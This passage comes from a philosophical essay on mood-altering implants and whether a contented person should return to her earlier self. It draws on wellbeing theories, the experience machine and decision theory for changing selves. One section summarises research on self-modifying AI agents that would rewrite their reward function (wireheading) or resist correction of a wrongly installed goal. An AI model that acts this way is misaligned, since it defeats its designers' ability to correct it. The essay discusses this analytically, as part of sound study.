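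But if Joan still cares about keeping her word, the second premise is false and the argument fails. Its defender would do better to make a weaker claim, which would be much harder to refute. As Williams points out, a person can have a reason to do something and stronger reasons not to, so the defender could accept that Joan has some reason to go back and argue that her reasons for staying as she is outweigh it.

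### Can judgement work without feeling?

Joan's promise helps only if the thought "I promised" can still get her to the drawer. Philosophers who follow David Hume hold that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. Some of them think a desire is partly a feeling.

In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Mogensen (2025) argues that an agent could manage without any feelings. He describes Artemis, perhaps an alien or a robot, who gathers evidence, judges what is worth doing and acts on her judgements, but never feels joy, sorrow, pleasure or pain. One might doubt that her behaviour would make sense as action.

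Mogensen tests this with Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he finds switched off. The man doesn't enjoy it and doesn't think any good will come of it. His disposition explains his behavior but doesn't make it sensible. Quinn thought that, for the act to make sense, the man would have to believe it was good in some way. Declan Smithies thinks he would need a feeling instead. Mogensen argues that either would be enough. If so, Joan's belief that she owes her sister a month would make sense of her pressing the switch, even if the thought didn't affect her mood. But if the manufacturer had built in a reflex that made her hand press the switch every ten years, her pressing it would make no more sense than the man's turning on radios.

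Mogensen is writing about every possible mind, and humans may be less flexible than Artemis. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient he called Elliot. Surgeons had removed a brain tumour and some damaged tissue from his frontal lobes. Afterwards Elliot still did well on intelligence tests and could list his options and their likely results, but he felt very little. He made a series of disastrous decisions and lost his job, his savings and his marriage. Damasio concluded that people need feelings to decide well. However, the injury could have damaged Elliot's feelings and his ability to make decisions separately. Joan's case also differs from Elliot's because she is cheerful rather than emotionally flat.

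Milder evidence points the same way. The Clinton voters who calmed themselves down intended to do less, although presumably their opinions had not changed. Losing a feeling seems to weaken a judgement's effect on action before it changes the judgement itself. Under gradients, Joan would still feel a dip at the thought of letting her sister down. Under constant bliss, she would feel equally wonderful whether she kept the promise or broke it, so she would have to act on her belief alone, as Artemis does.

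Whether the change is permanent matters too. Mogensen discusses Dale Dorsey's example of Stan, a successful city lawyer who thinks he should move to a small town near his family but is too burnt out to feel anything about it. Dorsey concludes that a person can value something without any feeling for it. Mogensen replies that Stan probably still has a warm disposition towards small-town life, which his burn-out is hiding. If Stan were instead full of energy but became glum whenever he visited the town, Mogensen thinks he would be wrong to believe that the move would be good for him.

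The implant may be doing to Joan what burn-out did to Stan. If she would love her old melancholy songs again within an hour of switching it off, she arguably still has the disposition to love them, and *S* may contain more than she can feel now. But if ten years of stimulation have changed her set point, or if an engineer had edited her genes before birth, she may have no such disposition.

### What might be missing from her life

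The people around Joan may care less about her motives than about whether she is missing anything. Philosophers disagree about whether she is, because they disagree about wellbeing, that is, what makes a life go well for the person living it.

Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good for a person in itself, and only pain is bad. If Joan's pleasure is real, they think she lacks nothing and would lose a great deal by going back. They can recommend a return only for the sake of other people, or to prevent more suffering later.

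Plato raised a difficulty for this view in the *Philebus*. Socrates asks Protarchus whether he would be satisfied to spend his whole life enjoying the greatest pleasures, and Protarchus says yes. Socrates then asks him to imagine that life without memory, knowledge, true belief or the ability to reason. Without memory, Protarchus could not recall that he had ever enjoyed himself. Without true belief, he would not realise that he was enjoying himself now, and without reasoning, he could not work out how to enjoy himself tomorrow. Socrates compares this to the life of a mollusc, and Protarchus has no answer. They also agree that nobody would choose a life of perfect knowledge with no pleasure or pain, so the best human life has to combine pleasure and knowledge.

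A hedonist can accept most of Socrates's argument. Memory and foresight are excellent means to pleasure, so a mollusc probably misses a great deal of pleasure. But if an engineer could guarantee the pleasure in another way, the hedonist would have no further objection to losing memory and foresight. Joan hasn't lost them, so the argument applies to her only if the implant slowly wears away her memory or judgement. It would apply fully to a civilisation that handed all its thinking to machines and kept only the bliss.

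Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Joan wants her present mood, and she has it, but the implant may be the reason she wants it. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a similar case, a willing addict who is physically unable to resist his drug but is delighted with his addiction. If it began to fade, he would do whatever he could to restore it. Frankfurt thinks the addict does not have free will, because he would take the drug even if he wished he didn't want it. But he also thinks the addict takes it of his own free will, because the desire that moves him is one he wants to be moved by.

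Joan resembles the willing addict if she would stay on the implant even after coming to disapprove of it. She has approved of it for ten years, so she has had no chance to find out whether she would. On the simplest version of the desire theory, Joan and the addict are equally well off, provided they get what they want.

Parfit thought this version gave the wrong answer. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines offering someone a lifetime's free supply of a drug that gives no pleasure but makes her strongly want another dose each morning. She would satisfy one more strong desire every day, yet few people would say her life had improved. Parfit suggests counting only a person's preferences about her life as a whole. For Joan, we would then have to decide whether to count the preferences she had before the operation or those she has now.

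Mogensen says there are good arguments for counting only desires whose objects would bring a person some positive feeling. This excludes Parfit's drug but not Joan's implant, which makes her feel splendid.

Objective list theorists hold that several things are good for people whether or not they want them. Typical lists include knowledge, friendship, achievement and virtue as well as pleasure. Joan could easily lack something good without missing it only if this view is right, but accepting the view doesn't settle whether she does. Her friendships might have grown shallow, or she might have made better friends because she is better company. Someone who holds this view would have to look closely at her last ten years before advising her to go back.

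The connection between Joan's pleasure and the good things in her life may also matter. Pummer (2017), in *Lopsided Lives*, considers a rule that things like friendship can make a life better without limit only if each comes with enough pleasure. The pleasure might have to occur at the same time as the friendship, be caused by it, or be about it. Under constant bliss, Joan would feel wonderful during dinner with her oldest friend, but not because of her friend. Under gradients, her friend would raise her mood from a 7 to an 8.5. A list theorist who thinks that people should enjoy their friends could reasonably accept gradients and reject constant bliss.

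Pummer uses such cases to challenge list theories. Many people think that if a life has no pleasure and a great deal of pain, no amount of knowledge or friendship could make it better than some limit. Suppose the limit is a score of 50, and that it applies to any life with at least 100 units of pain. If one life has 100 units and another has 99, and both gain more and more knowledge, the first never passes 50 while the second can reach a million. A single unit of pain would make an enormous difference, which Pummer finds hard to believe. He considers the reply that the boundary of 100 is vague, but on a leading theory of vagueness there is still a boundary somewhere. Some list theorists instead deny that any limit exists.

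Joan was low-spirited before her operation but not in agony, so Pummer's argument does not rule out her going back. It does suggest that the worse a person felt before the change, the less plausible it is that she should go back for the sake of knowledge or friendship.

### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment is the best-known attempt to show that how a life feels is not all that matters. He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. He expected most readers to refuse to plug in for life. If they refuse, they apparently care about something besides how their lives feel.

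Most people do refuse. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 84 per cent turned the machine down when Dan Weijers described it, and 71 per cent did when Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven used a shorter description. But Weijers judged that about a third of those who refused had ignored what they had been told, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down.

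Felipe De Brigard suspected that many people prefer the life they already have, so he told students that they had been living in a machine all along and asked whether they wanted to leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54 per cent of those told nothing about their real lives wanted to return to reality, compared with 13 per cent of those told they were really in a maximum security prison and 50 per cent of those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Each group had only about two dozen students, so the gap between 54 and 50 per cent is a single person. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still argues that attachment to the status quo and dislike of risk may explain much of the usual reluctance.

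Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, replies that the reversed story is biased towards the machine, because the machine is now the status quo. Weijers tried to avoid this bias by asking about a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in the machine and half outside it. Nearly all of Boris's best experiences happened in the machine, and a small majority thought he should choose the machine. Rowland kept Boris but made the two lives equally happy.

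| Question put to participants | Study | Share choosing reality |
|---|---|---|
| Would you plug into Nozick's machine? | Weijers | 84% |
| You have always been in the machine. Leave for an unknown life? | De Brigard | 54% |
| Leave for prison? | De Brigard | 13% |
| Leave for wealth in Monaco? | De Brigard | 50% |
| Which life is best for Boris, if the machine is far more enjoyable? | Weijers | about 45% |
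| Which is best for Boris, if both are equally happy? | Rowland | 90% |

Rowland concludes that many people value reality for its own sake but value pleasure more. This would explain why so few would leave for prison, and why so many want Boris to live in the real world when he would be just as happy there. It also suggests that most people would see some reason for Joan to go back, but not enough to justify a large loss of happiness. That would not prove them right, because a majority can be mistaken about what is good for people.

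The machine also differs from the implant in that it deceives people about everything, whereas Joan's house, job and friends are real. Someone who refuses the machine because she wants to live in the real world could still accept the implant without contradiction. Hindriks and Douven found that people were more willing to take a pill that gives pleasant experiences than to plug into a machine. Constant bliss is perhaps closer to the machine than gradients are, because a woman who feels perfect when her brother dies has lost touch with the event in one way, even though she knows what happened.

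De Brigard's reversal comes closest to Joan's situation. About half of the students who knew nothing about their real lives said they would leave a life they had no complaint about, without a promise of anything better. This is mild evidence that curiosity or love of truth can move people who are not suffering. But the students answered with their ordinary feelings intact. Some were probably uneasy at the thought of having been deceived, and Joan's implant would soften that unease.

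### Wanting nothing to change

An old and serious tradition treats Joan's lack of any wish to go back as the goal, though so far it has looked like a possible defect.

Epicurus, who taught in Athens around 300 BC, thought that the aim of life was pleasure, by which he chiefly meant a body free of pain and a soul free of disturbance. He held that once the pain of want is gone, pleasure can become more varied but cannot increase. He advised people to satisfy the few desires that nature makes necessary, such as hunger, and to give up those that have no limit, such as the desire for fame. By this standard, a king could not improve the life of a person who has bread, friends and no fears.

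According to Gloor's tranquilism, a moment of experience is as good as it can be for a person if and only if she has no craving for change in that moment. The stronger the craving, the worse the moment. The scale has no positive half, so intense pleasure, deep calm and complete absorption in a game are equally perfect. On this view, pleasure is valuable because it drives out cravings.

Gloor defends this with a comparison between pizza and potatoes. Most people would rather eat pizza. But someone who is enjoying her potatoes and not thinking about pizza is not bothered by anything, and to her the meal is flawless. Only someone comparing the two meals from outside would think hers is worse. John Stuart Mill said that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, and Gloor similarly replies that the fool doesn't notice anything missing.

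On this view, Joan's contentment is a success. Requiring a good design to leave her some discontent, so that she can object to it, means requiring it to leave her some suffering. Tranquilists could accept a little suffering to prevent more later, but not to preserve her right to be dissatisfied.

Tranquilists would also rank the three designs differently from Pearce. On their view, someone who drops from 90 to 72 on his scale and craves a return to 90 is, at that moment, worse off than a monk at zero who wants nothing. The patient in Tübingen may have been slightly worse off at 3 volts for having experienced 4. Gradients would be acceptable only if the dips motivated people without making them crave anything. Gloor thinks this is possible. A woman happily planning her holiday is working towards something she doesn't yet have, but she already feels good and doesn't need her feelings to change.

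The most serious objection to tranquilism is that it sets the standard too low. A person in dreamless sleep has no cravings, and Gloor accepts that unconsciousness is as good as the best experience. The Cyrenaics, a rival ancient school of hedonists, similarly objected to Epicurus that freedom from pain is the condition of someone asleep. If tranquilism is right, an implant that kept Joan permanently unconscious would be as good for her as one that made her happy, which is very hard to believe.

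Gloor replies that tranquilism is a theory only about experience, and that people's goals can matter as well. Joan may want to see her nephew grow up, and permanent sleep would prevent that even though it would never bother her. This is a good reply, but it weakens the case for leaving her alone. If her goals count against putting her to sleep, they can also count in favour of pressing the switch, provided she still has goals the implant frustrates.

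Epicurus would also have asked how Joan became calm. He thought people lose their fear of death and the gods by understanding nature, and he called good judgement the greatest good. His students could explain why they were no longer afraid, and they would presumably become afraid again if they discovered that the explanation was false. Joan would stay calm after almost any discovery. An Epicurean might regard her as lucky but not wise, and would want her to keep studying.

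A defender of the implant can answer that most contented people owe their contentment more to their genes than to philosophy, and that nobody tells naturally cheerful people they ought to earn it. If Joan's goals are intact and she has no cravings, he can fairly ask her critics what she wants and cannot have. They can reply that she might be unable to name it herself, and that she would be equally content whether or not there was such a thing. Gloor gives the critics some support by arguing that a severely depressed person can desperately crave change and still do nothing about it, because she has lost the drive to act. Joan's inaction therefore doesn't prove that she has no cravings, and a tranquilist would have to ask her whether she does.

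## Whose standards count, those before the change or those after?

Before the operation, Joan told her sister that she thought cheerfulness from a battery was a bit of a cheat. Ten years later Joan thinks her doubts were silly, but her sister still agrees with them. Asking Joan won't settle the argument, because her answer depends on whether she gives it before or after the operation.

### Agents that can rewrite their own goals

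The problem is easiest to see in a computer program, because a program's goal is a formula that the program may be able to edit. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a generally intelligent program whose designer wants it to play chess. The program types its moves into a text interface and earns reward for winning. Then it finds a bug that lets it type a command to replace its goal with one under which every situation scores 1, the maximum.

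Whether it types the command depends on how it adds up the future. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the goal it will have at that moment.
- An ignorant agent scores the future by its present goal, and expects to go on acting as it does now whatever it does to itself.
- A realistic agent also scores the future by its present goal, but foresees that a new goal will change how it acts.

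Suppose the program wins half its games. A win scores 1 and a loss scores 0, and each game counts for 90 per cent of the one before, so winning half of them is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9), or 5. If the program rewrites its goal, all moves will be equally good under the new goal, so it will play at random and lose every game.

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of rewriting it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
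| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Realistic | 5 | 0 | Keeps |

The hedonistic agent expects every game, even a loss, to score 1 under its new goal. The ignorant agent expects to keep winning half its games, so it doesn't object to the command and may type it by accident. The realistic agent foresees that changing its goal would lead to a long run of defeats, so it leaves the goal alone.

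Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of each result. A realistic agent may still alter itself, for example to run faster, but it will never choose an alteration that makes it worse at its original goal. The proof assumes that the agent knows what each alteration will do. It also does not rule out that the agent could keep its goal but tamper with the chess program to report wins that never happened. Everitt and Hutter (2016) treat that problem separately in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. They note that an agent built to maximise its reward signal would enter Nozick's experience machine, while an agent that cares about the state of the world would not.

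If all Joan wanted at forty was to feel better, the implant gave her that without changing her goals, and a realistic Joan could accept it with a clear conscience. The earlier and later Joans conflict only if the operation changed what she cares about, as it seems to have done with her doubts.

A realistic agent judges any change to its goal by the goal it has at the time, so its caution protects a bad goal as firmly as a good one. Suppose a technician mistakenly gives the chess program the goal of losing. Beforehand, the program would have resisted, because the change lowers its expected score under the old goal from 5 to 0. Afterwards, it loses every game on purpose, which scores 10 under the new goal. It would then resist having the old goal restored, because it would expect to lose only half its games, which scores 5 under the new goal. Everitt and colleagues concede something similar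 when they warn that an agent will resist correction if its designers gave it the wrong goal at the start.

The exception is the goal that scores everything at 1. If the technician had installed it, a realistic agent would have no preference between keeping it and going back to the old goal, because both would score 10. Likewise, someone in constant bliss who cared only about her feelings would not mind if her sister switched the device off. Someone living on gradients of wellbeing still prefers some outcomes to others, so she has a motive to defend her new way of feeling and the intelligence to do it well.

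Everitt and colleagues mention another drawback, which is that a realistic agent may remove its own habit of exploring, because exploring means trying things that look worse by its present standards. A contented Joan who has stopped trying things she expects to dislike would be doing something similar, and she would lose the experiences most likely to change her mind.

### Wants that fit what is on offer

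People's wants often drift towards what they can get. The Norwegian theorist Jon Elster called the resulting wants adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and concludes that they are sour. If poor people have stopped wanting what they cannot have, a government that looks only at whether people get what they want will conclude that the poor need nothing. Elster distinguished this drift, which happens without the person noticing, from the deliberate effort to want less that Stoics and Buddhists recommend.

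Joan fits neither description well. She chose the operation deliberately, but she didn't choose to lose her doubts, which disappeared while she was enjoying herself.

Elster suggested that if a person is free to do a thing and free not to, necessity cannot have shaped her wish to do it. Joan passes this test because she has her switch. But the danger in her case is that the current shaped her wish, which her freedom to press the switch doesn't rule out. Elster's contrast between adapting and learning is more useful here. Someone who has merely got used to a thing will get used to its absence too, but learning usually lasts. If Joan still approved of the implant after a month without it, she would probably have learned something about her old life. If her approval vanished with the current, that would be evidence against this, though not decisive, because low spirits can distort judgement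 too.

The problem is clearest in Parfit's example of a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a craving each morning and always satisfies it. *Global preferences* (2005) asks whether we should addict people to it by force. Suppose the craving has a strength of 9 and the victim's wish not to be an addict a strength of 4. Each day she satisfies the stronger desire and frustrates the weaker, a net gain of 5. Over forty years the gains total 73,000, so anyone who measures wellbeing by adding up satisfied desires has to recommend addicting her, a conclusion almost nobody can believe.

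If satisfying a craving that the drug produced doesn't count in the drug's favour, then satisfying Joan's wish to keep the implant shouldn't count in the implant's favour, to the extent that the implant produced that wish. Her pleasure, which is the implant's main benefit, can still count.

*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes a hypothetical pill that would make a happy person abandon her goals, her career and the people she loves, but raise her lifetime wellbeing. She would satisfy more desires in total because her new ones would be easier to satisfy. The essay argues that taking the pill could still be worse for her if she would rather honour the attachments she already has. On this view, the standards a person holds before a change can make it a bad one, however much she enjoys the result.

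The earlier standards cannot always win, though. Some philosophers argue from the past desires of certain dementia patients that it would be best for them to die. In *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, Hawkins considers three ways of making that argument and finds a flaw in each. A retired professor might always have said she would rather be dead than simple, and now spend happy afternoons feeding ducks. It is hard to see how her old opinion could make those afternoons bad for her. Joan is in a much better position than the professor, since she still has her wits and her old opinion was only that cheerfulness should be earned.

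### Asking the vampires

The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks some choices are difficult even before a person starts to compare standards. In *The Transformative Experience*, Paul imagines a single chance to become a modern vampire, who drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. Your friends and family have all changed already, and they urge you to join them. In Paul's account for Oxford University Press, the vampires say "I'd never go back, even if I could," but that they can't explain why to a mere human.

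Paul calls an experience transformative if you cannot know what it is like until you have had it and it also changes your core preferences. Tasting an unfamiliar fruit meets only the first condition, because it leaves you much the same person. Becoming a vampire meets both, so you can neither imagine the result nor be sure that your present preferences are the right ones to judge it by. The philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi, quoted in the New Statesman, asks whether the preferences that matter are those of your present self or those of a future self you may be unable to know.

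How far this applies to hedonic engineering depends on how large the change is. Joan had good weeks before her operation, and a mild uplift would give her more of them, so she could have a fair idea of what she was agreeing to. Nobody has had a week like the ones Pearce hopes for, in which the worst hour is better than the best hour anyone has known. A person deciding about that design would have to rely on the testimony of people who had already changed, as in the vampire case.

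The vampires' testimony has some value because they have lived both lives, while their friend has only been human. But they judge both lives by a vampire's tastes, and their memory of being human fades every year. Joan could at least return to her earlier state for a month and compare the two, provided the current hasn't changed her set point.

Paul suggests that people facing such a choice should ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. This lets them choose without pretending to predict what they can't. But it favours changing over changing back, since someone who has already been human has less to discover by being human again.

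### A committee of selves

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, thinks the difficulty can be managed mathematically. He treats a person as something like a company whose members are her past, present and future selves, with the present self as chief executive. The present self uses her own beliefs about what will happen, but scores each outcome by a weighted average of the scores that all the selves would give it.

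His example is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She likes some freedom in her work, so she scores conservation at 6 and police work at 2. But she has read studies which find that police training makes recruits value conformity more. If she joins, her future self will score police work at 18. Conservation would stay at 6 throughout. If *w* is the weight she gives her future self, police work comes out ahead when

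*2(1 − w) + 18w > 6*

which means when *w* is more than a quarter.

If Aneri has one past, one present and one future self and counts them equally, police work averages 7.3 and she should join the police. Pettigrew warns that, by the same calculation, a person living under an oppressive government might do best to learn to love it, even when she could have helped to overthrow it. He calls that conclusion monstrous in some cases, though in milder ones we say only that the person has sold out.

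He therefore proposes giving less weight to selves whose values are further from those of the present self. He supports this with Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist nobleman who signs a document giving his future estates to the peasants. The nobleman makes his wife promise not to cancel it, even if he later begs her to. When he is older and more conservative, he does beg her. Parfit thinks she should refuse, because in the sense that matters the man who begs is not the man to whom she made the promise.

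Suppose that before the operation Joan scored her ordinary life at 5 and a life with the implant at 3, because of her doubts, and that with the implant she will score it at 23. If she considers only one self before the change and one after, she should have the operation when

*3(1 − w) + 23w > 5*

so a weight of just over 10 per cent for her later self is enough. If the engineers made a stronger implant that her later self would score at 203, just over 1 per cent would do. Any fixed weight, however small, would give way to a sufficiently powerful design. Pettigrew's proposal can prevent this. Take an invented rule that divides 1 by the gap between the two selves' scores plus one. A gap of 20 gives the later Joan a weight of 1/21, and the implanted life averages about 4. With a gap of 200 it still averages just under 4. Joan should refuse in both cases.

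After the operation, the contented Joan becomes the chief executive. She scores her new life at 23, her earlier self scored it at 3, and going back is worth 5. She should go back only if her earlier self's score gets more than 90 per cent of the weight. The invented rule gives it 1/21, so she should stay as she is. The committee advises Joan to refuse the implant beforehand and to keep it afterwards, much as the realistic chess program acts to keep whichever goal it has.

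Pettigrew does allow past selves some weight if the present self benefits from their sacrifices. *Choosing for changing selves I*, a short account of the theory, suggests that a person may be obliged to consider those past selves' values. If the younger Joan spent years paying for the house that the older Joan enjoys, the older Joan should give her opinion some weight, though 90 per cent would be hard to justify.

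In her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, Burri (2022) objects that, on this theory, rationality alone requires only that the weights add up to one, so hard cases depend entirely on further judgements about which weights are reasonable. She also thinks that the rule of favouring nearby values can give the wrong answer. In her example, Fernanda would now like to spend a tenth of her retirement savings on quirky portraits, but knows that when she retires she will prefer to give the money to charity. By that rule, Fernanda should commit herself to the portraits today. Burri thinks it at least as reasonable to give the later self more weight, because the later self's values are morally better.

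Joan could be like Fernanda. Perhaps low spirits had made her grudging and the implant has made her generous. If so, the rule of closeness protected the worse Joan. Burri points out that Pettigrew's theory allows an additional rule favouring better values. But somebody then has to judge which Joan has the better values without simply asking one of them.

The arithmetic also works only if Joan's 3 and her later 23 are on the same scale. The implant may have made her more lenient, so that she gives every life 20 points more than she used to. In that case, her later score is weaker evidence of how good her life is than it seems. Pettigrew has a chapter on how to put the scores of different selves on a common scale. This is already hard to do for two friends, and a device that acts directly on mood makes it harder.

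### What later approval proves

Pettigrew argues that "Are you glad you did it?" is always the wrong question to ask Joan, though most people would ask her that instead of consulting the committee. In his example, pill A makes you love lemon sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream even more. Pill B makes you hate both, but the ice cream slightly less. A cafeteria offers pill A followed by the sorbet, or pill B followed by the ice cream.

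If you choose pill A, you will wish you had the ice cream instead. If you choose pill B, you will be glad to have the ice cream rather than the sorbet, but you will hate eating it. Pill A is better, although only pill B leaves you satisfied that you got the right dessert. To choose well, you have to compare how much you would like the sorbet after pill A with how much you would like the ice cream after pill B.

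Joan's gladness has the same weakness. She judges her life with and without the implant by the tastes the implant gave her. The fair comparison is between how good she finds her life now and how good she would have found her ordinary life if she had gone on living it. Her life with the implant may well be better by that comparison too, but her gladness doesn't show that it is.

Approval could still be evidence, even if it settles nothing alone. How strong it is depends on how often people would approve of a bad design. By Bayes' rule,

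*new odds = old odds × (share who approve of a good design ÷ share who approve of a bad one)*

Suppose an implant is as likely to be good as bad, and one person who has it reports on it.

| Approve of a good design | Approve of a bad design | Chance it is good if she approves | Chance it is good if she objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 99% | 98% | 50.3% | 33.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | Nobody objects |

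One person's approval is useful evidence that a design is good when people can tell good designs from bad ones fairly well. If 99 per cent of people approve of a good design and 98 per cent approve of a bad one, one approval is almost no evidence.

An objection can be much stronger evidence than an approval. In the 99 and 98 per cent case, one objection cuts the chance that the design is good from a half to a third, and it would take nearly seventy independent approvals to cancel it. So anyone running a trial of mood implants should listen very carefully to a participant who complains, even if only one does.

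Nobody knows what percentage of people would approve of a good design, or of a bad one. Under constant bliss the two percentages would presumably be equal among people who judge by how they feel. Approval might be more informative under gradients of bliss, since a person who still has worse days can connect those days with the implant. To measure the percentages, researchers would need a way to identify bad designs that doesn't rely on approval, such as checking whether people have dropped their friends or stopped opening their post. A philosopher who thinks a design is good simply because the people who live with it approve of it will reject such measurements, since for her a bad design with 98 per cent approval is a contradiction.

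Everitt and Hutter build a related precaution into an agent that has to learn what is valuable from the rewards it receives. They forbid any action that would predictably shift the agent's beliefs about what is valuable. They say that deciding to look in the fridge should not change your belief about whether there is milk inside, although seeing milk should. If you hold a picture of milk in front of your eyes as you open the door, you will see milk whatever the fridge contains. Before her operation, Joan could have predicted that she would approve of the implant. The surer she was of this, the less she could learn from her approval afterwards.

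The same calculation applies to doubts before the change. People often refuse unfamiliar things, so a refusal may be weak evidence too. If 70 per cent would refuse a bad design and 60 per cent would refuse a good one, a refusal lowers the chance that the design is good only from 50 to 46 per cent. Joan's sister would need to show that Joan's old doubts were more than nervousness about something unfamiliar.

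### Running the question in reverse

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, offer a way to check for that kind of reluctance, which they call status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is how things already are. In an experiment they describe, students received either a mug or a bar of Swiss chocolate at random and could then swap. About 90 per cent kept what they had, although roughly half would presumably have preferred the other gift given a free choice.

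The reversal test applies to anything that can vary by degrees. If someone thinks it would be bad to increase it, we can ask whether it would be good to decrease it. If she thinks that would be bad too, she believes the present level is better than the levels on either side. This is possible, but few levels are better than those on both sides, so she ought to explain why the present one is. If she can't, we have reason to suspect her of bias. Bostrom and Ord's main example is intelligence, but they say the test also applies to emotional wellbeing.

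Suppose Joan's sister thinks it would be bad to raise everyone's hedonic set point by one point. She would surely also oppose lowering it by one point, so she has to explain why the present level is better than a higher or lower one. That is awkward because people's set points already differ. Her own is higher than Joan's was, and she has never considered lowering it.

Bostrom and Ord consider four kinds of explanation. Joan's sister could say that evolution has already found the best level. They reply that our surroundings have changed since that level evolved, and that natural selection favours having descendants over being happy. She could point to the burden of the transition, but people would bear it once and enjoy the benefit for good. She could appeal to risk, though the results could be better than expected as well as worse. Or she could say that a happier population would consist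 of different people, so the change would not benefit anyone alive now. This is more plausible for a drastic change than for a small one.

Nesse's work on low mood gives her a better version of the evolutionary reply. If mood helps people judge when to abandon a failing project, raising it may do harm that raising intelligence would not. She would still need to show that the present average mood is about right for modern life.

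Bostrom and Ord also have a stronger version, the double reversal test. Adapted to mood, the scenario is that a chemical gets into the water supply and will make everyone a little gloomier. Doctors have a safe treatment that permanently lifts mood by the same amount, so people take it and feel as they always have. Years later the chemical is about to disappear, which will leave everyone slightly happier than before. Should the government add more of the chemical to keep people as they are?

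Hardly anyone would say yes. But if it is good to let mood rise in this way, it is hard to see why raising it directly would have been bad. This is a strong argument for small increases, because anyone who accepts the rise has already allowed for its risks and drawbacks. The treatment had no hidden victims either, since people were in their usual mood when they decided to let the chemical go.

Bostrom and Ord note that their test's verdict becomes less definite as the change gets bigger, because a wide range of levels is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one. Constant bliss also removes variation in mood, and agreeing repeatedly to a slightly better mood doesn't amount to agreeing to that. Clarke (2016) thinks that the test needs modifying, that Bostrom and Ord overlooked a way to answer it, and that it is useful in fewer situations than they supposed.

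The test also depends on the person taking it, who has a set point of her own. Bostrom and Ord report a survey of electricity customers in California, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. The customers chose among six combinations of reliability and price.

| Customers | Chose the level they had | Chose the other group's level |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable supply | 60.2% | 5.7% |
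| Unreliable supply | 58.3% | 5.8% |

Surveying only the first group would suggest that people are willing to pay for reliable power, while surveying only the second would suggest that they aren't. If mood works similarly, people with ordinary moods and people with implants will each prefer what they have, and each group will be able to explain what is wrong with the other. We can use the reversal test to challenge either group for rejecting change in both directions, but not to determine which group is better off.

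It may also be too lenient toward people who want a higher setting. Joan would refuse to have her implant set a little lower but may well agree to have it set a little higher, and then nobody could accuse her of simply preferring the status quo. The woman in New York who tampered with her stimulator to get more current would have given the same answers, so nobody could have accused her of that either.

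It would help to ask people who have lived at both levels, once at each level. The Parkinson's patient had known both mania and a clear head, but his doctors took his decision only when he was clear-headed. If Joan chose the implant with the current off as well as on, her sister would have few objections left. If she preferred whichever condition she was in, her case would be like that of the electricity customers, and somebody would have to judge between her two choices on other grounds.

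## Which designs would keep a way back open?

Joan can judge the implant with the current off only if something gets her to turn it off, and her switch has been in the kitchen drawer for ten years. An off switch doesn't guarantee a way back if the person holding it doesn't want to use it. Maslen, Pugh and Savulescu (2015), in *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa*, add that a patient who controls her own stimulator may keep it running just because it is rewarding, whether or not that fits her values.

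So anyone who wants to leave Joan a way back has to pick a design that makes it easier for her to reconsider, or add something that makes her reconsider.

### Five arrangements compared

The table rates four designs and a time-limited trial, in which a change ends automatically on a fixed date. "Access to the alternative" means the chance to experience life without the change, or at least to remember it clearly. The ratings are rough because nobody has tried most of these arrangements.

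| | Everyday motivation | Signal that the design is faulty | Access to the alternative | Ability to judge | Technical reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant bliss | Only if wanting still varies | None | Memory | Doubtful | Possible with an implant |
| Rotating euphorias | Fair | None | Memory | Better in calm moods | Hard if genetic |
| Gradients of wellbeing | Good | Weak, unless the uplift is mild | Memory, plus some similar days if the uplift is mild | Probably sound | Hard if genetic |
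| Suppressed negative emotion | Good for gains, poor for dangers | Weak | Good days as before, bad days from memory | Skewed towards risk | Easiest with a drug |
| Time-limited trial | Same as the design on trial | Comes when the trial ends | Certain | Returns when the trial ends | Likely if short |

Under constant bliss, Joan would feel equally good in any job, though she might still go to work if her wanting rose and fell separately from her pleasure. She would feel just as good if the design had a fault, and Pearce's comparison with mania suggests that she might find it hard to believe a fault was possible. Switching off an implant could bring her old mood back, at least in the early years.

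Link passes through three euphorias a day, moving on because each one goes stale. This keeps him from getting stuck in one mood, but it won't help him discover that the redesign was a mistake, because each change leads to another euphoria. His calm evenings do give him a chance to reconsider the morning's ideas. Gómez-Emilsson has a genetic version in mind, which would be hard to undo.

Gradients raise every feeling by the same amount, which keeps people motivated because most of their choices stay the same. Naturally cheerful people seem to think clearly, so judgement would probably remain sound too. But only if the uplift is mild will people still have days that resemble their old ones, or days bad enough to make the old life look attractive. Pearce's genetic route might also leave a person with no earlier life to return to, especially if her parents chose it before she was born.

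Without negative emotion, Joan would still pursue pleasures, but she would put her savings into her friend's restaurant because she would feel no dread. She would also lose low mood and boredom, the feelings most likely to make her question her whole way of living. If a drug produced the change, she could stop taking it.

A trial would have the faults of whichever design Joan was trying, but only until it ended. Her old mood would then return, whether or not she wanted it to, while she still remembered the new one well. The trial would have to be short, since some patients who had stimulation for more than four and a half years kept part of the benefit after it stopped.

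### A change that lapses

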